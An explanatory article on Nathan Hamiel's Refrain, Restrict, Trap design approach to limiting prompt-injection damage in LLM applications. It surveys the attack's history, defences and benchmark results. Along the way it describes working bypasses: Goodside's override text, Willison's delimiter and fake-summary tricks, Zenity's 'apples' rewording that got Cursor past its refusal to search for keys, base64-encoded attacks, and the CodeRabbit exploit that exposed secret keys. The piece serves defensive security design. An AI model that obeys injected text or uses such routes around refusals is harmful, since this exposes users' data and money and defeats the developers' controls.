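# Nathan Hamiel's Refrain, Restrict, Trap approach to prompt injection

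## What is prompt injection, and why did Hamiel say it could not be fixed in the model?

Refrain, Restrict, Trap (RRT) is a set of three design steps for developers who build a large language model into their software. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel proposed it in *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design* (2023), a post on the website of his employer, Kudelski Security. The steps are meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, an attack in which text that reaches a model diverts it from its developer's or user's task to the attacker's. Hamiel based them on the premise that no change to the model or its instructions would fully stop the attack, so developers should plan for it to succeed. He spends much of the post defending this premise.

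A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. The model then predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. Developers also train the model on instructions, so that when the prompt is a request, such as "translate this into French", the likely continuation is the translation.

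### The attack and its name

In many early products built on OpenAI's GPT-3, the developer wrote an instruction once, and the program pasted the user's text after it. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of how this could go wrong. He instructed GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, but the text was itself an order to ignore the directions and produce "Haha pwned!!" instead, and GPT-3 did. It did the same after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model and that it must not follow them.

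The software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) describes how strangers soon tried it on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which answered posts about remote work. One of them got it to reply "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The security firm Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

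In all these cases the attacker typed to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will later read on someone else's behalf, making that person the victim. Its real-world example was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, whose sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. Attackers could also plant instructions in emails to an automated assistant or in code in a public repository. The researchers compared processing such retrieved text to running arbitrary code. CISPA, the German security research centre where half of the team worked, later reported that the team had disclosed the problems to vendors including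 OpenAI and Microsoft, who could not yet fully fix them.

### Hamiel's worry in the spring of 2023

Hamiel came to prompt injection from conventional security. He leads the fundamental and applied research team at Kudelski Security, the cybersecurity division of the Kudelski Group. According to Kudelski Security's *Nathan Hamiel* page, he also sits on the review board of Black Hat, a large security conference, and leads its track on AI, machine learning and data science. The speaker notes for Black Hat's *The AI Summit* in 2025 credit him with nearly 25 years in the field and mention his blog, Perilous Tech.

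Two months before the RRT post, Hamiel (2023) argued in *Misconceptions and Realities of ChatGPT and Cybersecurity* that most talk of AI-supercharged hackers was hype and that the largest security risk was the integration of LLMs into applications. ChatGPT could then do little beyond answering, but OpenAI had just announced plugins, which would let it call outside services. Hamiel expected somebody to trick a previously robust application into ordering a pizza on a celebrity's credit card. People were already planting prompts on the web for models to find, which he called "a kind of reverse prompt injection", and he predicted that attackers would put prompts into log files in the hope that security tools would parse them.

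By May he was using the now standard word "indirect". He also wrote that he had named his main security concern about LLMs in an earlier post, probably the one from March. His concern there was integration in general, and he used planted prompts to illustrate it. The two concerns are closely linked, because a planted instruction matters much more when the model that reads it can send money or delete files. Hamiel noted that with plugins, Bing Chat and the OpenAI API (the interface through which other programs call OpenAI's models), people had already connected models to bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets with the goal "maximize money", and he called the results "predictably laughable".

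Hamiel's own demonstration is much smaller. It uses an LLM to check whether a text contains the word "attack", and should return True if it does and False if it doesn't. He ran it on three inputs for which the right answers were False, True, True. With a prompt injection among the inputs, the program returned False, True, False, missing the word in the last text.

Hamiel calls this program a toy, and nothing leaked and nobody lost money, but it illustrates prompt injection better than the usual example, in which a model prints "lol" on command. He compares that example to the harmless pop-up box that security testers use to show that a website will run their script. In the toy program, the attacker used the text being checked to change the result of the check. A test of the output's format would not catch the wrong answer, because False is one of the two values the rest of the program accepts.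 The same attack on a fraud check or a content filter could cause harm. The program also didn't need an LLM to search for the fixed word "attack", since a single line of ordinary code does that without error, which leads to the first of Hamiel's three steps.

### What a chat application sends

To explain why the usual remedies fail, Hamiel describes how a chat application works, using code that calls GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's chat API. Each call sends a list of messages, and each message has content and a role. The "system" role is for the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. The "user" role is for what the person typed, and the "assistant" role is for the model's earlier replies. The API he describes kept no record of the conversation between calls, so the developer's program had to store the conversation and send all of it with each call.

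In his example, a user asks about the Ford Motor Company's first production vehicle. The first call contains two messages: a system prompt describing a helpful bot, and the question. The model answers that it was the Model A of 1903, followed by the Model T in 1908. The user then asks how many were sold. That question can't be answered on its own, so the second call contains four messages: the system prompt, the first question, the model's first answer and the new question. The model replies that Ford sold more than 15 million Model Ts.

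Hamiel points out that this is the wrong car, since the question followed an answer about the Model A. Nobody was attacking the model, but the mistake shows how loosely the messages steer the result. The program supplied all the context needed, and the model still answered about the wrong car.

The role labels are loose in the same way, which matters more for security. A label is just one more piece of information in the input, although the labels look like a system of permissions in which the developer outranks the user. Training can make a model more likely to favour the system message over a conflicting user message, but no separate mechanism checks each output and blocks those that put the user's instructions above the developer's. Hamiel reports that prompt injection was still possible when the user's role was set properly.

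### Begging the model

Hamiel's main argument is that all the content goes to the LLM together, and there is "no good way to separate the user input and the instruction input". The model has to maintain attention over the entire input at once. In a transformer, the design behind these models, attention is the operation that lets the model draw on other tokens as it processes each one. A sentence in a pasted document can therefore influence the output through the same mechanism as a sentence from the developer.

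The remedies Hamiel had in mind try to separate instructions from data by adding more text to the prompt. His example is *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, a course by the machine-learning educator Andrew Ng, which recommends putting delimiters (here, triple backticks) around untrusted text to "avoid prompt injection". Hamiel describes this approach as "basically begging your application not to do something".

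Two weeks earlier, Willison (2023) had tested the same advice in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*. Ng taught the course with Isa Fulford, in partnership with OpenAI. In their example, the model was told to summarise a delimited text that contained an order to write a poem about panda bears. When Willison ran it, the defence appeared to work, because the model summarised the order instead of following it. He then beat the defence in two ways. The first was to put the delimiter itself into the untrusted text, so that the enclosed part seemed to end early. A developer can counter that by stripping delimiters from the input or by generating random ones that an attacker cannot guess. The second attack used no delimiters. Willison wrote two sentences in praise of owls, the second worded like a finished summary, then asked for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem. The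 text had made the original task look complete, so a new request could naturally follow.

Willison's explanation agrees with Hamiel's and is more concrete. The model receives its input as a single list of integers, in which the delimiters are integers like everything else. An attacker can look for any sequence that outweighs the developer's words, and there are effectively unlimited sequences to try.

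### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A careless program pastes whatever the user types into a command, such as "find the user whose name is X". An attacker can then enter a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by a command to delete the table of users. The database receives both commands in one string and runs them both.

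Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the user's name and passes the name separately, and the database software guarantees that whatever fills the placeholder is treated as a value. If an attacker enters a deletion command, the database searches for a user with that text as a name. Hamiel says LLMs lack this separation of command from data: "That's not how transformers work."

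In his first post on prompt injection, Willison wished for a version of the GPT-3 API with one parameter for the instructions and others for blocks of data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for instruction and input, but injection through the input field still worked because the separation did not hold inside the model. Four days after that post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that parameterised prompts of the kind he wanted were extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

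Researchers at UC Berkeley have since tried to train models to separate instructions from data, using a method they call structured queries. A front end puts the system prompt and the user's data into special formats, and developers train the model to read them. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* reports that this significantly reduces the success of some injections, but others still get through. Training a model this way makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule them out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection.

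### Is the argument sound?

The weakest part of Hamiel's case, taken literally, is his emphasis on everything going to the model "at once". If OpenAI stored the conversation on its own servers and the developer sent only the newest message, the servers would still have to give the model the whole conversation, and an injection would work as before. The toy program does not depend on a chat history. Sending instructions and data together is also not dangerous in itself, since a parameterised query and its values can reach a database in the same request. The database is safe because its software enforces a boundary between them after they arrive. An LLM has no such boundary, and that is enough to support Hamiel's argument.

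Hamiel does not spell out another reason to doubt that the SQL fix could simply be copied. A database can compare the characters in a username without interpreting them, so treating the name as inert data loses nothing. An LLM that summarises an email has to process it as language, including any requests in it, because a good summary may need to mention that the sender wants a reply by Friday. The content has to influence what the summary says without influencing what the model does next. Separating those two influences requires a judgement about meaning, which the model has to make while it is the target of the attack.

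Hamiel's most careful claim is that, because of how transformer-based LLMs work, "you can't fully remediate prompt injection attacks today". The words "fully" and "today" limit the claim, and he does not offer a proof. Elsewhere in the post he says more loosely that the proposed fixes "all fail" and that prompt injection is "here to stay". But he also grants that people have tried methods that "kind of work", and he ends with the fairly modest forecast that the problem will last "for quite some time". His argument would not cover a model with a real internal separation between instructions and data.

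Others have put similar limits on the claim. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Exercise caution building off LLMs* that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) is a paper by researchers including Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Andrew Paverd of Microsoft. In a passage that Willison quoted with approval, they say they think reliable safety guarantees for general-purpose agents (LLMs that call tools and take actions) are unlikely as long as the agents and their defences rely on "the current class of language models".

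A practitioner might object to the word "fully". In *Improving LLM Security Against Prompt Injection* (2024), the consultancy Include Security accepts that no complete defence exists but worries that developers have concluded they can do nothing. It recommends role-based APIs and carefully designed system prompts because they lower the risk. That is compatible with what Hamiel wrote, though not with the tone of "begging". How much a lower risk is worth depends on the threat. A measure that works 95 times in 100 is a large improvement against accidents, but Hamiel has in mind a motivated attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. He describes the system under attack as having a single interface and "an unlimited number of undocumented protocols".

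The advice Hamiel goes on to give depends only on the modest version of the claim, that no model on sale in 2023 had solved prompt injection. A developer about to connect a model to customers' email that year did not need to know whether some future architecture would solve the problem, because the application would be exposed in the meantime.

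## What do Refrain, Restrict and Trap ask a developer to do?

Hamiel wanted RRT to reduce damage such as exposed private data and lost money. He did not try to address jailbreaks, in which a user gets a hosted model to bypass its maker's restrictions. He also excluded misinformation and output that developers didn't intend, such as insults to a customer. He called the three steps a start and said they were not comprehensive.

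In August 2025 Hamiel restated RRT in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, an essay written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The essay retells how a software developer talked a car dealership's chatbot into offering a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1 and calling the offer legally binding. This would only embarrass the dealership if the chatbot can do nothing but chat, but it could do damage of the kind RRT addresses if the chatbot can also issue sales contracts.

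Hamiel says that before taking any of the steps, developers should work out who would want to attack the application and what they would gain. He also advises keeping defences simple, because exotic ones can make matters worse.

### Refrain

Refraining means leaving the LLM out of all or part of the application. Hamiel tells developers to decide by asking how much harm failure or manipulation would do, what the LLM lets the application do that it couldn't do before, and what an LLM does better than the other available methods.

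He gives no scale or threshold, so two careful developers could reach different answers. His later examples help a little. In July 2025, on Facets.cloud's podcast *AI x DevOps*, he called a chatbot that answers frequently asked questions relatively low risk, and contrasted it with one that gives medical advice and prescribes drugs.

Refrain still applies after a developer decides that the LLM is worth the risk. Hamiel recommends breaking the job into steps and using the model only for the steps that need it, rather than handing it a large block of text and letting it work everything out. Ordinary code is better at many of the steps, such as transforming data or formatting output. It is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same result for the same input, whereas an LLM given a word limit does not reliably keep to it.

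Most of Hamiel's reasons for splitting the job into steps come from software engineering. LLMs are slow, and an application built in separate steps is easier to maintain. But splitting the job also helps against injection, because an attacker who controls the model's output doesn't control calculations done without the model. How much it helps depends on what the model passes on. If the model writes a free-form plan and the code carries it out, the attacker still controls the whole job.

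Hamiel calls leaving the LLM out entirely "a 100% guaranteed way" to eliminate the exposure. It is the only part of RRT that guarantees this, though the guarantee is close to a truism.

### Restrict

Hamiel thinks one of the best ways to limit the damage from prompt injection is to limit what he calls the execution scope, the set of functions, data and people that the LLM's actions can affect. He reduces this to whether running the LLM affects one person or many. An injection that deletes everybody's email at a company is far worse than one that deletes all of one employee's email, even if the injected text is identical. ChatGPT before plugins had a very small scope, since people who injected it affected only their own session.

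He therefore recommends running the LLM in the context of an individual user. On the Facets.cloud podcast, he described what happens when a company instead puts a chatbot over all its documents. The model does not understand permissions, so if the finance department's files are included, any employee can learn a colleague's salary just by asking, without any prompt injection. One remedy consistent with his advice is for the program to fetch only documents that the employee is allowed to open. Salary files the employee cannot open then never reach the model, so neither a question nor an injection can reveal them.

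Hamiel also wants the application to run with limited permissions. If it must have elevated ones ("you really, really shouldn't"), a person should approve any potentially devastating command before it runs. A database account without the right to delete tables can't delete them whatever the model has read, so permissions are more reliable than any instruction in a prompt. Human approval is less reliable. Marcus and Hamiel point out that a developer in a hurry could easily approve a malicious code change, much as people accept terms of service without reading them. Approval probably works best when requests are rare enough for someone to read each one.

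Hamiel asks developers to isolate applications so that the LLM feature of one can't reach the data or functions of another. He would have thought this too obvious to mention, but ChatGPT's plugins had already allowed "Cross Plug-in Request Forgery", in which text that one plugin fetches leads the model to call a different plugin. He compares this to a web browser without the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another site's data. He had covered the same problem at Black Hat in 2008, in applications that outside developers wrote for the social network MySpace.

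The fix is harder for an LLM than for a browser. A browser tracks which site each script came from, so it can apply the rule. An LLM can't reliably keep text from two plugins apart when both are in its input, for the same reason that it can't separate instructions from data. The developer has to enforce the separation outside the model, for instance by giving each application its own session and credentials.

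Many developers use containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine. On the Facets.cloud podcast, Hamiel described two ways a container can fail to contain the damage. If it holds secret keys as well as the agent, an attacker who can run their own code inside it, known as remote code execution (RCE), can send the keys out. Hamiel and his colleagues have done this. If the container has no secrets but has internet access, an attacker can still route attacks on other people through it.

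Developers should also restrict the untrusted data their application takes in, "where possible". Hamiel warns that this data comes from log files, other applications and users as well as the web. The qualifier is needed because an email assistant has to read what strangers send, whereas a research tool can be limited to a list of approved sites.

In 2023, Hamiel advised against using agents. He thought LLMs were too unreliable and too opaque for systems that start other agents and act without a human.

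### Trap

Trapping means checking the text that goes into the model and the output before it reaches a user or another program. The checks can remove parts of the text, limit its length or apply any other rule the developer chooses. Hamiel suggests building on NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for such checks, instead of starting from scratch.

He is less confident about this step. He writes that developers have always tried to solve security problems by checking inputs and outputs, and that this is "incredibly hard to get right" even when the system behind the checks is deterministic. Heavy-handed checks can also drive users away, and he thought OpenAI's were too heavy-handed in some cases.

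Hamiel seems to contradict himself here. In the same post, he says untrusted text is difficult to sanitise because prompt injections use natural language and don't rely on special characters. On the Facets.cloud podcast, he said that "LLM firewalls", which try to block injections, "all fail", but in the same answer he recommended checking inputs and outputs.

Enforcing a fixed rule about form is different from trying to recognise attacks, and this distinction mostly resolves the contradiction. Suppose a program uses an LLM to sort emails and accepts the model's output only if it is exactly one of five labels. The check requires no description of attacks because it only compares the output with five strings, and nothing an attacker writes in an email can add a sixth.

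A filter that tries to recognise attacks has to catch every way of wording them. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity against Cursor, an AI coding tool. Cursor refused to search a repository for API keys, the codes that let programs use a service. Zenity's Marina Simakov then asked it to search for "apples", which she defined as any string beginning with "eyj", the opening characters of a common type of access token. Cursor complied. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury concluded that guardrails are "soft" and that developers should use "hard boundaries". Hamiel's own example on the Facets.cloud podcast was base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A model can decode base64 text and respond to it without being asked to decode it, so an attack written in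 base64 would get past a filter that looks for suspicious English phrases.

Fixed rules can also fail, because an output can have a permitted form and still be wrong, as the answer False was in Hamiel's toy program. A rule limits the outputs an attacker can choose from, but the developer still has to make sure that the shop, bank or hospital can tolerate each one. This works for what Hamiel calls "very pointed specific features", but a feature that writes prose has no short list of permitted outputs. For such a feature he would still try to detect attacks, arguing that nothing is foolproof and that developers should put roadblocks in an attacker's way regardless. That is reasonable if the application can withstand the attacks that the detector misses. On the podcast he described Trap as the final step, after the developer has restricted the LLM as much as possible.

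Where the checks go also matters. At the same conference, Zenity's Tamir Ishay Sharbat said that agents often filter their input and output but have "no filter between the LLM and its tools", according to SC Media. Hamiel's 2023 wording covers this gap, since he wants rules on whatever the model passes to "another process". A developer who thinks of output as the text on the user's screen could easily miss the gap.

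### A worked example: the refund assistant

An invented example, not one of Hamiel's, shows how the steps combine. A shop with 10,000 customers builds an assistant that reads their emails, answers them and issues refunds. In the first version, a single LLM does all of this, and it can look up any customer and pay any amount to any bank account. An attacker writes in about a broken kettle and adds a paragraph telling the model to refund every order from that month to a bank account the attacker specifies, then reply with the customer list. If the model obeys, and each customer placed one €40 order that month, the shop loses €400,000 and leaks all its customers' data.

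The developers begin with Refrain. They decide that the LLM is better than other methods only at working out what a rambling email is about, so they have it choose one of five labels: refund, exchange, delivery, complaint or other. Ordinary code finds the order number in the email, checks the return period, reads the price from the database and refunds the card the customer used. It also sends a standard reply for each label. The attacker's email can still get the model to answer "refund", but the model no longer handles bank accounts or customer lists. However, the code has access to all 10,000 accounts, so if the attacker lists other people's order numbers, the code will refund those orders too. The shop would lose that money, although it would go to the customers' cards and not to the attacker.

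Restrict limits what the same malicious email can do. The code now matches each email to one customer's account, and the customer has to confirm through a link, because anyone can forge a sender's address. While handling the email, the code can access only that account. It can make one refund per email, and an employee must approve any refund above €50.

For Trap, the developers add the rule that the model's output must be exactly one of the five labels. The original email may well fail at this point, because a model that followed the email's instructions would produce something like "Refunding all orders". The code would reject that and pass the email to an employee, and the shop would lose nothing. A more careful attacker could ask the model only for the word "refund", which the rule allows, and get up to €50. But an ordinary false complaint about the kettle could have got the same money,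 so prompt injection no longer gives the attacker an advantage.

The number of emails is still unlimited. An attacker with 100 accounts, each with a €50 order, can send 100 emails and take €5,000 in refunds that are all within the rules. Hamiel's question about whether the LLM affects one or many doesn't catch this, because the answer is "one" for each refund. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the total, say €500 of automatic refunds a day, after which every request waits for an employee. Ten fraudulent emails could use up that allowance early in the day and leave honest customers waiting, but most shops would prefer that to an unlimited loss.

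### How the wording changed by 2025

| Step | Hamiel, 2023 | Marcus and Hamiel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Weigh the LLM's risk against its value, and leave it out of every step that doesn't need it | Keep LLMs out of high-risk or safety-critical uses |
| Restrict | Limit the execution scope, untrusted data and agents | Limit execution, permissions and access, such as which files a system can read and execute |
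| Trap | Apply rules to inputs and outputs, such as limits on length | Check inputs and outputs for attacks and for leaks of sensitive data |

Marcus and Hamiel give RRT only a few sentences, so some of the difference comes from shortening, but the change to Refrain is still substantial. Hamiel had said much the same on the Facets.cloud podcast a month earlier. He said that the first thing to ask about any use of AI is whether it is "high risk or safety critical", and that he wouldn't want ChatGPT running air traffic control. This test is easier to remember than three questions, and it rules out some uses altogether.

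But the short version no longer tests whether the LLM is useful. The toy program that looked for the word "attack" would fail the 2023 test, because ordinary code does that job better, but it would pass in 2025 because it is neither high-risk nor safety-critical. The refund assistant would also be worse under the short version, since much of its improvement came from taking payments away from the model. Hamiel still held the underlying idea. At Black Hat in August 2025, he complained that generative AI is "over-scoped", with the same AI answering questions about Shakespeare and helping to write code, and SC Media reports that he called for specialised systems instead.

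By then he also had a separate framework, SPAR, for judging whether an AI system is safe to use at all. In The AI Summit's *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025), he listed its four requirements: security, privacy, alignment and reliability. SPAR covers matters that RRT leaves out, such as whether a product serves its user's interests.

The new wording of Restrict reflects a change in Hamiel's concerns. His examples in 2023 were mailboxes and plugins, but by 2025 they were coding agents that read and run files on a developer's machine. Marcus and Hamiel still think the best defence is not to use such agents at all, but they doubt that many developers will resist them. They therefore pass on advice from Nvidia researchers to give the agents less autonomy and less access to files.

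Trap includes checking the model's output for leaks. The 2023 post already listed the exposure of sensitive data among the harms to reduce, and Hamiel explained on the Facets.cloud podcast that somebody who injects a prompt may be trying to get such data out, so the output is worth checking. The check matters more when the model can write freely. The refund assistant chooses among five labels, so its output can carry little more than two bits of information per email. If the shop let the model write its own replies, a single reply could contain a customer's address. A leak check would then be useful, although an attacker might get past it by telling the model to write the address in base64.

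## Has the evidence since 2023 supported him?

Hamiel claimed that nobody could fully fix prompt injection inside the LLMs of the time, and he gave advice about the applications built on them. Later evidence bears on the claim and the advice separately. If someone had since found a full fix inside the models, most of RRT would be unnecessary. The advice could also fail even without such a fix, for instance if limiting an application's powers left it useless.

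### Defences in and around the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has moved close to Hamiel's position. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection. He calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix the ordinary kind, but he thinks they can only make attacks on an LLM less likely and less harmful. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM, which is the same advice as Hamiel's Refrain.

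This is one expert's judgement, and it rests largely on the same reasoning about how LLMs work. David C also links to an experiment that tests the claim more directly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set out to break 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of the 12 defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or with attack software not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and revised the attack, with plenty of computing power. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

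Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences reword the prompt, one by marking off text with special delimiters and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had beaten these as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones beat both more than 95% of the time. Against one defence that trains the model, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Structured queries, a method from Berkeley, failed in every case the team tried. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design that method, also worked on this study. Adaptive attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The team also compared its automated search with human contestants on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded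 in all of them.

These results support Hamiel's scorn for delimiters and "LLM firewalls". However, the test favoured the attacker. In the filter tests, the attacking program could see how confident the filter was, which a real attacker often can't. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could hold at all, and did not try to measure how much effort it took to break them. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, though limited. The defences they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not directly measure what the newest models can resist.

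### The best case for training

The companies that build those models report much lower rates. One of their methods is to train a model to rank instructions by source, which OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from web pages and tools comes last. Trainers show the model many conflicts between instructions of different ranks and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. This is more than the "begging" Hamiel complained of, because it changes the model as well as the prompt. But it still depends on the model correctly identifying what counts as an instruction and whose it is.

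OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect injections on this ranking (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for Hamiel's argument because he was worried about text that applications pick up from elsewhere. About one indirect attack in 35 got through, a failure rate hundreds of times higher than for direct attacks.

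Attack success rates have fallen fast in Anthropic's results. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 through a web browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The table adds figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so only the two rows for 15 attempts allow a direct comparison between models.

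| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks, by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General injection test, by Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
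| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same | 15 | 2.0% |

### Is a low rate low enough?

The table shows why a success rate for one attempt can mislead. For Opus 4.5, the measured rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 34% for 10 and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.047, that gives 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. Retrying therefore helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

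Limiting the number of attempts is difficult. David C suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures could reveal it. That works if the attacker practises on the victim, but if the product is on general sale, the attacker can buy a subscription, practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that works.

An attacker can also try many victims once instead of one victim many times. If a criminal sends the same email to 10,000 people whose assistants each have a 2% chance of obeying it, about 200 of the assistants would obey. A user might reasonably accept a 2% risk if the assistant can only mislabel an email, but not if it can empty a bank account.

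Even a measured attack success rate of zero depends on which attacks the testers tried. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test of Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. His attack led the model through sensible steps that ended in running his code. Because it contained no malicious instruction, even a model that ranked instructions perfectly could fall for it.

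More training data may not close such gaps. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. In November 2026, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, recorded successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

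Hamiel's careful claim, that nobody can fully fix the problem in the model, has held up for three and a half years. His looser claim that the fixes "all fail" has held up less well. An attack that works once in 50 tries is much less of a threat to a low-stakes application than one that works most of the time, and training has achieved that kind of improvement on some tests.

### Designs that contain the attack

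Containment has developed further since 2023 than RRT itself has. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send today's schedule to my boss John Doe." A privileged LLM reads only this request and writes a short program that reads today's calendar, formats the text, and emails it to John Doe's address. Because the privileged LLM has not seen the calendar, nothing an attacker has written there can influence the program it writes.

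Ordinary software then runs the program. To format the calendar text, it calls a second, quarantined LLM, which has no tools. The result goes into a variable that the privileged LLM can refer to but never reads. The software also keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks this record against a security policy, which might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

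If an attacker plants a calendar entry telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox, the assistant won't do it, because the program has no step for that. But the entry could still corrupt the formatted text, and the boss would receive a false schedule. CaMeL guarantees limits on what the agent does and where data goes, but it doesn't guarantee that the content is true.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, and an undefended system solved 84%. The difference is modest, but the benchmark probably overstates how well the design would work for some uses. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", no program can plan the task before reading the email. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a careless policy would let bad tool calls through.

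CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, although several people, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, worked on both papers. It is a different kind of defence because, although an adaptive attacker can search for words that change a model's behaviour, no wording in the calendar can add a line to a program that is already written. The attacker would need a bug in the software or a gap in the policy.

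*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes CaMeL's approach among six patterns. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the simplest pattern, the LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, much like the refund assistant with its five labels. In another, a separate LLM reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by sending an actual invoice.

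Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately give up generality in all six patterns. They doubt that general-purpose agents can yet be reliably safe, so they ask which narrower agents can be both useful and safe. This agrees with Hamiel's advice to use an LLM only for the steps that need it.

Hamiel tells developers to limit what the LLM can affect, but the patterns, unlike RRT, specify which decisions the application must make before it reads untrusted text and what may pass from that text into a later action. His test of whether the LLM affects one person or many is also incomplete. An email assistant that acts only for its owner passes the test, yet a stranger's email could still make it use any of the owner's permissions against them. David C recommends a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges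 should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email can do only what the stranger could do. RRT is broader in one respect, because developers following it first ask whether the application needs an LLM at all.

### Break-ins at two code review companies

Hamiel's team has supplied evidence for Restrict. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, his colleague Amiet (2025) examined a popular service that uses AI to review changes to software. CodeRabbit also runs conventional code-checking tools on the changes customers submit. Amiet got one of these tools to run his code on the company's production server, where he found many of its secret keys. One of them would have let him act as CodeRabbit on GitHub, a site where developers store code. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to change their code, and the company claimed on its website to have a million repositories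 under review, so Amiet concluded that an attacker could have altered about a million projects. He tried the key on only a few accounts to confirm that it worked.

While the attack was running, CodeRabbit's AI reviewed the malicious submission and posted a warning about a critical security risk. The server ran the code anyway, and nothing connected the warning to the decision to run it. Amiet recommended assuming that hostile code will run, isolating the tools, giving them no secrets and restricting their internet access.

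CodeRabbit accepted the finding. *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that this one tool had been running outside the sandbox, the isolated environment CodeRabbit used for such services. Staff disabled the tool within an hour of the report, replaced the relevant keys within three and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. It has since automated the check that keeps services inside the sandbox.

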